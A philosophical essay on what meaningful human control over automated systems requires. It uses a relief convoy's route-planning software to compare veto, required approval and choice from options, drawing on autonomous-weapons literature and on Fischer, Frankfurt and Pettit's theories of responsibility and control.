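Suppose the planning system shows the officer only a line on a map and the word "safe". She can refuse the route, but she would be guessing. She needs to know which bridges it crosses, when someone last inspected them and where the system's assessment is uncertain. Miller likewise requires enough information for a "morally informed" judgment, which takes more than technical data. The officer should also know that the route passes through a crowded village, where an attack on the trucks would endanger bystanders.

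She needs time to use this information. Under required approval, the trucks wait for her, but she still has only three minutes for each route if the system sends her twenty an hour for twenty convoys. Under an override, the delay before departure has to be longer than a proper check takes.

Information and time are of little use to an officer who cannot interpret what she sees. She has to know, for example, that a bridge with a limit of ten tonnes will not carry a loaded truck. Miller wants controllers to understand what the technology can do and be trained to use it. He also wants designers to build it so that a trained person can use it competently. He adds that controllers must be morally responsible people, which excludes psychopaths.

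An officer with all of this may still approve a route she thinks is dangerous. If her superior records each refusal as a delay and reads out the totals at her annual review, she has a strong motive to accept doubtful routes. Shany and Shereshevsky could say she is still free to choose. This may explain why we would blame her if the bridge collapsed, but it doesn't protect the drivers. Miller wants institutions to design roles so that the people in them can exercise moral judgment responsibly. For the convoy, that might mean her superior reviews approvals as closely as refusals, so that she has to defend both.

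Her refusal must also take effect. When her approval is required, the trucks stay where they are if she refuses. With an override, her message has to reach the drivers, and it will not if they have already entered a valley without radio coverage. Even a message that gets through may do harm if it halts them where armed groups lay ambushes. Miller requires that an operator be able to shut a weapon down and take control of it. The officer would similarly need a way to bring the trucks back or direct them to a safe place.

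Finally, she needs to be able to accept the consequences of refusing. Miller requires that shutting down a weapon leave the armed force no worse off than if nobody had activated machine control. The relief organisation could fail this test if it dismissed its human route planners when it bought the system, because a refusal might then leave it without a route.

Yet Miller's test may be too weak for the convoy. A refusal leaves the trucks in the depot, where they were before, but the hospital may run out of insulin that night. The officer might then accept a route she would otherwise reject. Her choice is reasonable, since a dangerous road may be better than certain deaths, but the veto no longer gives her much control over which dangers the drivers face.

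The organisation could keep a backup plan or let her ask for another route. If she can also say what was wrong with the last one, she begins to influence what the system proposes. Even without giving reasons, she might affect later proposals if the system learns to anticipate her refusals.

### Commanders and their staffs

Perhaps the most familiar argument for the veto is that people in charge often approve what others have drafted. Ministers sign regulations that officials wrote, and commanders approve plans that their staffs drew up, yet we still say that the minister or commander decided. If a general decides where a convoy goes by approving a staff officer's plan, it seems arbitrary to say that an officer who approves a computer's plan does not decide.

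Miller describes a military team that divides its work this way. A soldier reports that a man is digging in the ground and seems to be laying a bomb. A drone crew studies the video and correctly judges that he is laying one, the commander orders an attack, and the operator fires. The commander relied on other people's judgment of what the man was doing, but she is still responsible for his death.

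Miller explains this through collective responsibility, by which he means joint responsibility. Each team member does their own part intentionally, believing that together they will achieve a shared aim. Each is responsible for that part and, jointly with the others, for the outcome. Institutions can write such duties into people's roles in advance, and Miller thinks this can close responsibility gaps. For instance, an operator has a duty not to fire if the attack would be unlawful, even though she acts under orders.

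A human analyst shares the commander's aim that the man should die only if he really is laying a bomb, and she can answer for a false identification. On Miller's account, a machine that takes over her work can do neither. So when he describes weapons that require human approval, he keeps a human analyst in the team to verify the target the software has selected. He also warns that analysts must resist relying too heavily on the software.

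Joint responsibility could make the convoy officer's position fairer. If a bridge collapsed, she might share responsibility with the people who maintained the road data and the managers who bought the system. Miller extends responsibility to designers and manufacturers who knew that a weapon's effects would be unpredictable. But an organisation cannot give someone control just by assigning her a share of the blame. A programmer who wrote the routing software for a parcel company might not know that the convoy exists, so it would be hard to say she shares its aim.

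The comparison with a staff also leaves out what commanders do before they approve a plan. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process*, a chart of how US Marines plan operations, begins with a step called problem framing. The commander and staff use their experience, expertise and judgment to describe the current situation and the one they want to bring about. The results include an approved mission statement, the commander's intent and guidance for developing "courses of action", the military term for options, so the staff has the commander's guidance before it develops options.

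US doctrine has also required staffs to offer a choice, at least at the highest level. The 2017 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning*, since replaced, required combatant commands (the headquarters in charge of US operations in a region or a field such as transport) to prepare several feasible options for decisions by the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The requirement does not show that every junior commander receives more than one plan. NATO's planning doctrine, *AJP-5*, includes risk management in each stage of planning, so staffs should consider a plan's risks well before a commander approves it.

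If the convoy officer worked as these documents describe, she would first tell the system what mattered, perhaps that the trucks must reach the hospital by evening and stay out of crowded villages. The system would then offer her several routes that met these terms, and she would choose one. In the original example, she has no say over the terms and sees one route at a time. The staff analogy therefore gives much less support to a bare veto than to human approval of machine proposals that the human has helped shape.

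Defenders of the veto might reply that real commanders do not always follow doctrine. A tired colonel may give his staff no guidance and sign the only plan they bring him, and we would still say that he decided. But unlike the convoy officer, he could have told his staff what he wanted, and he can still send them back to draft something else.

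## The case that approval of a machine's proposal is too little

The convoy officer, unlike a commander who briefs his staff, starts thinking about a route only when one appears on her screen, and she has only that one to consider. Several critics of autonomous weapons think this is too little human control. They want a human to deliberate before a machine proposes anything, or at least to choose among several options.

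### Sharkey's five levels

The roboticist Noel Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapts research on how people supervise machines and distinguishes five levels of control:

1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program provides a list of targets and a human chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack.
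4. A program selects a target and a human has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

At level 3 a person must approve the machine's proposal, as the convoy officer does, and at level 4 a person has a limited time to override it. Sharkey calls level 1 the ideal, thinks level 2 could be acceptable if the person really deliberates about the targets on the list, and rejects the rest.

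His reasons come from psychology. People reason quickly and automatically when they ride a bicycle, and slowly and deliberately when they weigh a diplomatic decision. Deliberate reasoning takes attention and memory, so stress or hurry easily disrupts it. Automatic reasoning starts first and suppresses doubt. It also leads people to invent causes and intentions and to ignore missing evidence. Someone who sees people loading muckrakes onto a truck may mistake the rakes for rifles. A man firing a rifle may look hostile to someone who hasn't noticed the wolf that is after his goats.

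Automatic reasoning also favours accepting suggestions. Sharkey expects an operator who relies on it to agree when a computer suggests a single target, and he cites an experiment with missile operators in support. Choosing from a list demands more of her. *Losing control of our humanity* (Sharkey and Brehm, 2014) explains that she would have to judge whether an attack is necessary and whether any of the suggested targets is permissible, and then select the one likely to cause the least civilian harm. To do this, she has to compare them. If the convoy officer sees three routes, she has to find out how they differ, and she may notice that one runs through a crowded village. She has less reason to check what a route runs through if it is the only one she is shown.

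But a person given a list may not compare the options on it. Sharkey warns that people tend to accept the top item of a ranked list unless they have the time and attention to deliberate. The officer might treat a route marked "recommended" much as she would treat a single proposal. The list might also contain three routes over the same cracked bridge and omit the safe back road. Sharkey's levels describe what a person does with the options she receives, but not how good those options are.

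He objects to the override partly because a short deadline leaves no time for doubt. He mentions the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war and killed three airmen. He also argues that an override undermines the presumptions in the laws of war that protect civilians, because the attack goes ahead unless someone intervenes.

Sharkey has been less consistent about required approval. He and Brehm called it unacceptable in February 2014. The next month he spoke at an expert meeting in Geneva, and his summary in the meeting's report, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014), states that such approval could be acceptable with enough time to deliberate. In 2018 he rejected it again. This suggests that his line between choosing and approving rests on a prediction about how people behave, which could be wrong for a particular system.

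Sharkey's necessary conditions for meaningful human control give the same impression. A commander needs full awareness of the target area, the ability to notice and react to changes, active mental participation in the attack, enough time to deliberate, and a way to call the attack off quickly. She does not need to have chosen the target. If an officer approved single routes under equivalent conditions, Sharkey would need a further reason to deny that she controls the convoy.

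### A human decision about each use of force

Peter Asaro, who wanted a human to approve every attack shortly before it happens, relies more on law and human rights than on psychology. In *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems*, he argues that the legal rules on telling combatants from civilians, on proportionate harm and on military necessity implicitly require human judgment. He concludes that the authority to start using lethal force must stay with a human who has a duty to make a considered and informed decision, and that nobody can legitimately delegate it to an automated process. He wants a treaty to require such a decision "in each and every use of force".

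The legal step is open to dispute. McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, points out that the laws of war do not explicitly require any specific type or degree of human intervention. He finds one simple limit, that personnel must be able to intervene enough to meet their normal obligations. Asaro claims only an implicit requirement, so both could be right about what the law contains. But McFarland's limit would allow veto power alone wherever that is enough for a soldier to do her legal duty.

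Asaro thinks putting a human in the loop is not enough. He describes a poorly trained person who watches a stream of designated targets and presses a button to authorise each attack. Such a person may be no better than an automaton, which is also why Roff and Moyes excluded the uninformed button-presser. Asaro argues that although human decisions can be degraded to the level of a machine's, this is no reason to lower our standards and let the machine decide. He considers it irresponsible to design a system in which people are likely to decide under the conditions he describes.

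His principle rules out relying on an override alone, because someone could die without any human having decided on it. It does not clearly rule out required approval, since a human could still make a considered decision about a target that software found. But that decision has to concern the lives at stake. An operator who approves an attack because the system has been right all year has judged the system's reliability but hardly considered the people on her screen.

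### Horowitz and Scharre's three components

Horowitz and Scharre worked from the weapons that armed forces already use. In an article for Just Security, they argued that a definition of meaningful human control should not exclude large numbers of weapons that have been in use for decades without controversy. Such a definition would miss whatever is new about autonomy. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, found three essential components of control in current practice:

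- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- Operators have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
- Designers and testers have made sure that people can control the weapon effectively, and operators have proper training.

This standard is weaker than Asaro's. A decision "about the use of weapons" could cover a whole engagement, whereas he wants a decision for each use of force. The standard also doesn't depend on who first suggested the target. The convoy officer would meet its civilian equivalent if she had only a veto, provided that she is informed and trained and that someone has tested the planning system properly.

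Careful thought at the screen cannot replace the testing component. CNAS, the think tank behind the study, told the UN in a 2015 statement that testing should take place in a realistic operating environment. For instance, engineers who simulated an armed group on a paved road could discover in an afternoon that a planning system had merely learned to propose paved roads.

Current practice may not be a good guide to what control requires. Some weapons may have avoided controversy because they rarely endanger civilians, even though nobody has much control over them while they fire. Sharkey and Brehm give the example of systems that shoot down incoming shells and missiles. These react within seconds, so operators can do little more than switch them on and off, but armies have so far placed them where there are no civilians. We may accept them because we need less control there, in which case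 we can learn little from them about the control we need elsewhere.

### Matching the level of control to the task

Daniele Amoroso, a professor of international law, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of technology, argue in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021) that human control must always fulfil three roles, though they reject a single standard for every weapon.

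One is to prevent failures, and they call the human in this role a "fail-safe actor". They mention image classifiers that mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors that a person would easily have caught. Even a machine that does better than humans on average may make such mistakes, because it does not perceive the world as humans do. This is a good argument for letting a human reject a machine's proposals, but a weaker one for making her find the targets, since she can catch such an error by recognising the school bus when the machine proposes it as a target.

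Human control must also keep someone accountable. Amoroso and Tamburrini are concerned with the responsibility gap in criminal law, where a conviction requires proof that a person had the required intent or knowledge. They do not think compensation from the state would close this gap, because criminal trials also condemn the act. So they want enough human control over targeting that a commander cannot plead that she had no way to foresee the weapon's error.

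The last role is to keep moral agency in the decision. A machine is not a moral agent, so it must not decide whether anyone in a war, combatant or civilian, lives or dies.

How much control these roles require depends on the weapon, its target and its surroundings. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose rules of the form "if the mission is of this kind, then humans must have at least this much control". The "if" part covers what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. The "then" part uses Sharkey's levels with small changes. Their earlier version of the model, in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), has the same structure.

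Unless states agree on an exception, a human must select the target or choose it from a list. The later version of the model allows for these exceptions:

- **Targets chosen beforehand.** Approval may be enough if humans selected the target during planning and the operator only has to confirm that the attack is still lawful.
- **Places without civilians.** Approval may also be enough against people or inhabited objects on the high seas or in a desert, for instance. The operator can then check whether anyone there is out of the fight, such as a wounded soldier.
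- **Defence against objects.** An override may be enough for a weapon that only defends against objects, such as Israel's Iron Dome when it intercepts rockets. The 2019 version allowed this for all purely defensive weapons.

A weapon that learns, operates in a swarm or circles for hours looking for a target is harder to predict, which is a reason to return to the stricter levels. Amoroso and Tamburrini generally reject weapons that attack with no further human involvement, including those whose defenders say that earlier planning provides enough control.

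In the first exception, humans have already made the decision, and approval is its last step. In the convoy example, the officer would have chosen the route last week, and the system would ask her this morning to confirm that the bridge is still standing. Usually, though, the system picks the route and she has no part in the choice. If we applied the default rule for weapons to her, she would need a list of routes to choose from or the power to draw her own.

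The exception for deserts and the high seas is harder to reconcile with the default. There the machine selects people to attack, and a human only approves. If her approval keeps moral agency in the decision in a desert, it should be able to do so in a town. Mistakes are more likely in a town and do more harm to civilians, so the stricter rule seems to rest mainly on the need to prevent failures. Amoroso and Tamburrini could reply that an operator faces a harder moral decision in a town and may not have the time or information to make it properly. They also present the default as a precaution, so they do not have to show that approval always fails there.

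### What the control is for

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues that people who call for human control often fail to say what they want it for. She distinguishes five purposes, and the choice among them affects where in the process a human belongs and what that person needs to know.

One purpose of human control is safety. When that is the purpose, Davidovic thinks evidence alone should decide where to put the human. A veto improves safety if people are good at catching the machine's mistakes, but it doesn't help when the machine never proposes the safest option. If the convoy officer rejected more good routes than bad ones, safety would be a reason to take her veto away.

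Another is responsibility. Kakko (2022), in *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept*, imagines a person in a box who presses "yes" or "no" when a system suggests an action. If she and the system would each be right 99 times out of 100, accuracy gives us no reason to keep her. But only a human can answer for the remaining error, and a veto at least makes that human easy to name. Davidovic adds that the person responsible should probably have enough of an explanation to form a justified belief, which a bare yes-or-no button would not provide. She distinguishes this from a narrower kind of accountability, which sometimes requires only that we can find out why a system chose one option over another. Software that records its reasons may serve that purpose better than a veto.

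If the purpose of human control is to protect the dignity of the people a weapon may kill, most accounts require a human to be the last link before the death and, in a meaningful sense, its immediate cause. Required approval can meet this condition because nothing happens until the human acts, but a power to override cannot meet it if the human stays silent. Resting the whole case on dignity is risky, however. Amanda Sharkey (2018) notes that the concept is ambiguous and that other weapons compromise dignity too, and she advises critics of autonomous weapons to use several kinds of objection.

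Human control may also be meant to let the people affected by a decision consent to it or contest it. Davidovic's example is parole, where prisoners should understand a risk assessment well enough to challenge it. The convoy officer's veto does little for the drivers who must take the road or the villagers who live beside it. If the drivers held the veto, they could refuse a road they feared but could not propose another, which is a serious limitation if the aim is to give them a say in the plan.

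The remaining purpose is to maintain trust in an institution, and the appearance of control may be enough for that. Davidovic mentions a human backup in a self-driving car who makes no statistical difference to safety but reassures pedestrians. She leaves open whether reassurance is a good reason to have one. A veto serves this purpose too easily, because the relief organisation could truthfully tell its donors that a human approves every route even if the officer has never refused one.

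### Does careful deliberation amount to control?

Someone might object that Sharkey and Asaro confuse deciding well with having control. A distracted driver who takes a corner too fast is driving badly, but she still controls the car. An adviser may study a plan for a week and have no control over whether anyone adopts it. On this view, an officer who approves a route after two seconds controls the convoy, but carelessly.

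The objection holds for some of the demands. A commander who fails to look for the target that would cause the least civilian harm may violate her duty while fully controlling the attack. But deliberation matters for control when it makes the officer's answer depend on the route's faults. If the officer would approve a route over a cracked bridge as readily as one over a sound bridge, her answer would be the same whatever the system proposed, and the system alone would determine where the trucks go. The distracted driver differs if she would still brake when a child ran into the road.

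But this reply does not justify every demand for deliberation. An experienced officer might recognise a dangerous route at a glance and refuse it, and it would be odd to say she lacks control because she decided quickly.

The reply also doesn't show that she needs a list. A better argument for the list is that it gives her more power. With three routes, she can choose which road the trucks take, rather than only accept or refuse the one proposed. The difference is smaller if the system proposes another route each time she refuses. But she then has to judge each route without knowing whether the next will be better, and she may refuse the best one in the hope of a better one.

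### Would a human who chooses first decide worse?

Another objection is that people may make worse decisions if they choose for themselves. At the 2014 Geneva meeting, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that humans have a "rather dismal record" of ethical behaviour in battle. Soldiers take revenge for their losses, misinterpret unclear orders and act out of fear. A robot would not need to protect itself, so it could hold fire when it was unsure of a target. It could also combine information from more sources than a person can. If Arkin is right, requiring humans to choose targets could lead to more civilian deaths.

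He also mentioned "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to make new information fit what they already believe. He cited a belief that such failings led the USS Vincennes, an American warship, to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Kakko uses the same disaster to argue for more human control, blaming the ship's air defence system for misidentifying the airliner as a fighter. Because they disagree about whether the people or the machine was at fault, the case does little to settle which should choose first.

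Sharkey replied to this kind of argument at the same meeting. He said that human failure at a task does not show that a machine would do better, because the humans may have been working in a way that does not suit human psychology. He wanted computers to search large data sets and humans to make the judgments that require deliberation. Arkin had tested his prototype only in simulation and did not claim it was ready for use. *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) adds that moral arguments for autonomous weapons too often rest on an abstract and idealised picture of them, and that such weapons also erode their users' moral restraint.

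These replies cast doubt on letting a machine decide alone, but they do not show that a human should choose before seeing the machine's proposal. Sharkey himself warns of confirmation bias, the tendency to select information that supports what one already believes. An officer who has drawn her own route may look for faults in the system's alternative and overlook those in hers.

She could reduce this risk by first giving the system guidance, as commanders give their staffs, without choosing a road. The system could then list its routes in no particular order. She would not have to plan better than the machine, but she would have thought about the task before seeing its proposals. The organisation would have to test whether this makes convoys safer. If it proved slightly less safe than letting the system choose, those who want human control for the sake of safety should give up this practice.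 Those who value control for the sake of dignity might keep it, but they would owe the drivers an explanation of why the extra risk was worth taking.

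## Whether the power to refuse amounts to control, and to responsibility

If a bridge collapses under the trucks, people will find the convoy officer's name on the approval. Whether they can fairly blame her depends on what kind of control her veto gave her. The theory of responsibility behind the tracking and tracing account distinguishes guidance control from regulative control, and a driving lesson shows how someone can have one without the other.

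### The car with dual controls

*Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (Fischer 1997) begins with an ordinary driver who turns right in a car that works properly. She has guidance control because she steers the car to the right, and regulative control because she could have steered it to the left. In the next case, she drives a driving-school car with a second set of controls for the instructor, and she again turns right. If she had shown any inclination to go another way, the instructor would have taken over and made the car go right, but she shows none and he does nothing.

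The learner steers exactly as the ordinary driver did, so she still has guidance control. She lacks regulative control because the car would have gone right whatever she tried. In *Responsibility and Self-Expression*, Fischer (1999) describes having guidance control without regulative control as controlling one's behaviour without having control over it. He argues that guidance control is the only kind of control that moral responsibility requires.

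In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) imagined a man called Black who wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and will intervene only if Jones is going to decide on something else. Jones chooses the action for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Frankfurt thought it clear that Jones is as responsible as he would have been without Black. If so, a person can be responsible for an action even though he could not have avoided it.

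Both cases are about the person who acts, whereas a veto holder resembles the person who stands by. Suppose the planning system takes the learner's seat and the convoy officer takes the instructor's, so that the system steers. Unlike the learner, the officer has some power to make things go differently, but she lacks the kind of control the learner had, because she isn't steering.

This is a problem for the view that a veto is enough. On Fischer's theory, the officer seems to lack the control needed for responsibility, because the power to veto is a different kind of control, which responsibility doesn't require. In the driving example this would hardly matter, since the learner could be held responsible for the turn, but a planning system cannot be. Miller argues that machines are never morally responsible because they cannot recognise moral reasons as such, however well they follow rules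 that stand in for them.

The officer has less power than the instructor. An instructor with his own steering wheel can send the car left, whereas her veto is more like a brake pedal. She can stop the convoy but not redirect it, so she lacks part of what Miller requires of an override. She has regulative control over whether the trucks take the proposed road, but not over which other road they take.

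Some philosophers would rate her position more highly, because they think responsibility does require regulative control. Miller includes the ability to do otherwise in his account of human control. On this view, as Fischer describes it, people are responsible when they make a difference to the world by choosing among paths that are really open to them. The philosopher Keith Wyma proposes a similar test, under which a person is responsible for an act only if she could have done something else that would have relieved her of responsibility for it. An officer with a working veto easily meets this condition, since she could have refused.

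Fischer prefers to think that we value responsible behaviour as a kind of self-expression. On this view the veto gives her less of what we value. Her approval may express her judgment that the medicine is worth the risk to the drivers. But a route that winds past two villages and a quarry expresses nothing about her, because she had no part in drawing it.

Wyma has another example that suits the officer better. When he was four, his father took the training wheels off his bicycle and ran alongside, hands around him but not touching, ready to catch him. Wyma rode straight down the street and then wondered whether the triumph was his. He decided it was, because he could have faltered and didn't. His father didn't ride the bicycle, but he did have some control, because he would have kept Wyma from crashing.

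### Control by standing ready

The political philosopher Philip Pettit calls this kind of control "virtual". A virtual controller lets a process run by itself as long as it goes the way she wants, and would step in if it didn't. Because she would step in, she has control even while she does nothing. In Frankfurt's case, Black has virtual control over what Jones does. This doesn't reduce Jones's own control, since he still guides his action while Black ensures the result.

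If Pettit is right, the machine can steer while the officer is in control, as with the boy and his father. But virtual control depends on what she would do. An officer who stopped reading the proposals in March would not step in when a bad one arrived in June. She would still have her authority and her button, but what the trucks did would no longer depend on her judgment.

The officer's virtual control also extends only as far as her power to intervene. Black could get exactly the action he wanted, by persuasion or by something worse. The father could keep the bicycle upright, but he could not make his son enjoy the ride. The officer can refuse a route, but she cannot use that power to send her trucks down a road the system never proposes.

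Pettit makes a related distinction between authorial and editorial control in his work on democracy. Voters have a kind of authorial control over government because elections influence who the lawmakers are and what they aim to do. An editor can shape a newspaper considerably without writing any of it, and citizens have similar editorial control when they can contest a law or decision the government has already made, for instance before a court or an ombudsman.

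Yet Pettit thinks a democracy needs both elections and contestation. Elections help get citizens' shared interests onto the government's agenda, and contestation helps weed out policies that do not serve those interests. Rejecting bad policies cannot make up for a good one that nobody proposed. An officer who can only approve or reject proposals also has less power than most editors, who can commission articles and send drafts back. She is like an editor who receives one article at a time and must either print it or leave the page blank.

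### Owning the machine's part in the decision

The officer might have guidance control after all if the planning system is not a separate driver. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat autonomous systems as part of the mechanism through which people act. On this view, the officer could guide the convoy through the planning system, much as a driver guides a car through its power steering. But to have guidance control, she would also need the mechanism that combines her and the system to be her own.

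Their example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin suggests that the officer would own the planning system if she had chosen to rely on it, knew roughly when and how often it goes wrong, and accepted that she would have to answer for where it sent the trucks.

A coin is an easy case because everyone knows it is random. Suppose instead that the officer believes the system avoids dangerous roads, but it has only learned to prefer paved ones. She may sincerely accept responsibility for her decisions, but she has a false idea of how she is making them. Whether she owns the mechanism depends on her evidence. She might if the supplier gave her good grounds for her belief, but not if she never asked for any.

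Her reliance on the system must also be free of certain kinds of influence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention brainwashing, strong nudging and entrapment as grounds for disowning a mechanism. Suppose the supplier earns a fee for every truck that uses a toll road, and designed the screen to make toll routes look safest. The officer's approvals would then serve the supplier's purposes as well as hers. Once she found out, she could fairly deny that the process behind those approvals had been her own.

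A mechanism that is her own must still respond to reasons, and Fischer distinguishes three degrees of responsiveness:

- **Strong.** If there were sufficient reason to act differently, the person would recognise it and act on it.
- **Weak.** There is at least one possible situation in which the person would act differently because she had reason to.
- **Moderate.** The person meets the weak standard and also shows a minimally coherent pattern in what she recognises as a reason.

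Fischer requires moderate responsiveness. An officer who would refuse a route only if the screen showed the road on fire is weakly responsive at best. An officer who refuses one bridge because its eight-tonne limit is too low for her trucks, but sees no problem with a seven-tonne limit on another, doesn't show the pattern he requires. He doesn't require strong responsiveness, because weak-willed people can be responsible too. An officer who sees that a bridge is unsafe but approves the route to avoid an argument with her superior may be fully responsible for doing so.

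Fischer applies the test to the mechanism that actually produced the decision. Suppose the officer approved the route out of habit, without reading the inspection report, and would have noticed the crack if she had read it. The test then applies to her habit, not to the careful reading she could have done. If that habit would have led her to approve almost anything, she probably lacked guidance control at that moment, even though she had the report, the time and the authority to refuse.

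A critic could object that she was making the same kind of decision as usual, only badly. Fischer admits that he has no explicit criterion for telling one kind of mechanism from another, so his theory does not settle whether the critic is right. She may be responsible either way. If she let the habit develop when she could see where it would lead, her responsibility traces back to that earlier failure, as a drunk driver's does to the decision to drink.

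*Agency without Action* (Bonicalzi and De Caro, 2024) contrasts theories that base responsibility on control with theories that hold people responsible for actions that reveal their values and the attitudes they endorse on reflection. On a theory of the second kind, the officer might be to blame because her habit shows how little the drivers' safety matters to her. That may be a good reason to criticise her, but it does not mean she has any more control over the trucks.

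### Saying yes and failing to say no

When approval is required, the officer's approval is an action. It sends the trucks out, and we can judge it as we judge other actions that people take on advice. With an override, the trucks may leave because she did nothing to stop them, so we need to know when people are responsible for the results of what they fail to do.

In Fischer and Ravizza's best-known example, a man called John is walking along a beach when he sees a child struggling in the water. He believes he could save the child with very little effort, but he can't be bothered, and the child drowns. Unknown to John, sharks between the beach and the child would have eaten him if he had jumped in. Fischer thinks John is responsible for deciding not to help and for not trying, but not for failing to save the child.

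His explanation is that responsibility for an omission like this has two stages:

1. The person's failure to move in a certain way must come from his own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism.
2. The result must be sensitive to that failure, so that a different movement would have led to a different result.

John passes the first stage because he could have found enough reason to jump in, but he fails the second because the child would have died anyway.

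The second stage places heavy demands on an override. If the trucks crash in a valley without radio coverage, the officer is not to blame for the crash, just as John is not to blame for the drowning in the case with sharks. Having too little time can also remove blame. In another version of the beach case, there are no sharks, but the child drowns one second after John decides not to help. Similarly, an officer who has ten seconds to stop trucks that need thirty to brake is not responsible for failing to prevent the crash, though she may be responsible for not trying.

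The philosopher Alison McIntyre describes a forest ranger whose position is closer to the officer's, since his job includes stopping disasters. He ought to start a small fire to burn the timber in the path of a large one, but he is too lazy, and the forest burns. He does not know that the petrol has leaked out of his truck and his matches are wet, so he could not have lit it anyway. McIntyre and Fischer agree that he is not responsible for failing to stop the large fire. An organisation that does not maintain its stop button puts its officer in the same position. She may feel terrible afterwards, as the ranger does, and only the investigators will discover that the button did not work.

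Fischer's account does not imply that the officer has an excuse whenever refusing would have made no difference. Suppose her approval is required and she approves a route over a bridge she knows is cracked. If she had refused, her superior would have overruled her and sent the trucks over the same bridge. It still seems wrong to excuse her just because her superior would have done the same.

Fischer deals with such cases by appealing to what he calls triggering events, which would start a new chain of causes leading to the same result. When we test whether a result was sensitive to what someone did, we have to leave out any triggering event that did not actually occur. An arsonist cannot excuse himself by pointing out that lightning would have struck the house an hour later. The superior's order is such an event too, so we leave it out. Without it, a refusal would have kept the trucks in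 the depot, and the officer is responsible for sending them.

The sharks do not count as a triggering event because they would not have started the drowning, which was already under way. They would only have blocked the rescue. This seems to be the right distinction, though Fischer concedes that the notion of a triggering event has unclear boundaries.

The case of the superior also shows that responsibility for an approval is poor evidence that the veto works. The officer is to blame for approving the route, but her refusal would not have protected anyone. If an organisation cites its disciplining of people for bad approvals as proof that humans control its convoys, we should also ask what happened to the routes those people refused.

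### When something would have stopped her from refusing

In Frankfurt's variation on the beach case, there are no sharks, but if John had even begun to consider a rescue, an irresistible desire to do something else would have driven the thought from his mind. He could not have saved the child here either, yet Frankfurt and Fischer both hold him responsible for failing to. The desire played no part in what he did, and the child would have lived if he had jumped in.

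A designer could build something of this sort into a planning system. The software would detect hesitation from the movement of the officer's cursor and, whenever she seemed about to refuse, display a message so reassuring that she always gave in. If she approved a dangerous route without hesitating, the message would not appear, and on Fischer's view she would be as responsible as she would be without the software. If the message did appear and overwhelmed her judgment, she would have an excuse.

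Someone might reply that the officer still had an alternative that morning, since she could at least have hesitated. Fischer calls such alternatives "flickers of freedom" and thinks they are too slight to support responsibility. She doesn't choose an involuntary twitch of the hand, and it would have led only to an approval for which she was not responsible. Byrd (2007), however, argues in *Moral responsibility and omissions* that only a rational agent can be the intervener in a successful example of this kind. If he is right, we cannot draw Fischer's conclusion about the officer until we decide whether the software is a rational agent.

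Whether or not she is responsible, this officer has no working veto, because she could never have refused a route, though she did not know this. Frankfurt's cases may show that a person can be responsible without being able to do otherwise. But they are of little help to an organisation that wants its officers to catch mistakes, since an officer must be able to refuse a route in order to stop a bad one.

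The wider dispute about omissions remains open. Swenson (2016), in *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions*, uses the beach cases to argue against Frankfurt that some people who fail to act are not responsible for what they fail to do, and that we should say the same of people in Jones's position. Cyr, in *Semicompatibilism and Moral Responsibility for Actions and Omissions*, accepts Frankfurt's conclusion about actions and argues that the requirements for omissions should match. Fischer defended matching requirements in 1997 but later returned to the view that they differ.

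The designer of an override does not need to settle this dispute, because on either view the signal has to reach the drivers in time. If responsibility for an omission requires the ability to do what one omitted, the officer must be able to stop the trucks. If it requires only guidance control, it must be true that an attempt to stop them would have succeeded.

### Letting a route go and never seeing it

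Another problem with an override is that the officer can fail to use it without knowing there was anything to stop. According to the review of *Omissions* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Randolph Clarke distinguishes refraining, which is intentional, from merely omitting. An officer who studies a route and lets it go refrains from stopping it, while one who misses the route because she is on the radio merely omits to stop it.

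Fischer's account has trouble with the officer on the radio. Because it is hard to say what mechanism produces a failure to act, he looks at the mechanism that produced what the person did instead. John's failure to jump in comes from whatever led him to keep walking. The officer's failure to stop the trucks would then come from whatever led her to answer the radio. That mechanism may respond to reasons very well, since she would have put the radio down if someone had shouted that the building was on fire. The trucks would also have stopped if she had pressed the button. She therefore seems to pass both stages and to have guidance control over her failure to stop a route she never saw.

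She need not be responsible, though, because responsibility may require more than control. *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, which criticises Fischer and Ravizza's view, notes that they allow for a further requirement that the person is aware of what she is doing, or can at least reasonably be expected to be. Whether we can blame the officer then depends on whether she should have been watching the screen. We probably can if she ignored an alarm that sounds before each departure, but probably not if her superior ordered her to the radio and nobody took her place.

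Required approval avoids part of this problem, because it is hard to approve a route without knowing that one is approving something. But the approver may still have little idea what she is approving, which raises the question of what she needs to understand.

### What the approver has to understand

The tracing condition requires at least one person who can understand both the system and her own answerability for it. An organisation can easily make an approver aware of her answerability by recording her name beside every decision, but this does not help her understand the system.

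She does not need to be able to read the system's code, but she should know what information it uses, where its proposals tend to go wrong and what will happen if she approves one. For example, she should know if its bridge records for the northern district are two years old. If she has a handbook that tells her this and time to read it, she is in a position to understand, and if she never opens it, her ignorance is her own fault. If the supplier never discovered that the records were old, no handbook could have helped her, and perhaps nobody meets the condition.

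The officer needs this understanding before she has to decide. Like van den Hoven's pilot, she should check her working environment, asking before her first shift how many routes she will have to judge in an hour and whether her refusals take effect. If she finds that she cannot judge the routes properly and says nothing, she is responsible for a later mistake because she kept quiet. If she reports the problem and her superior tells her to carry on, much of the responsibility is his.

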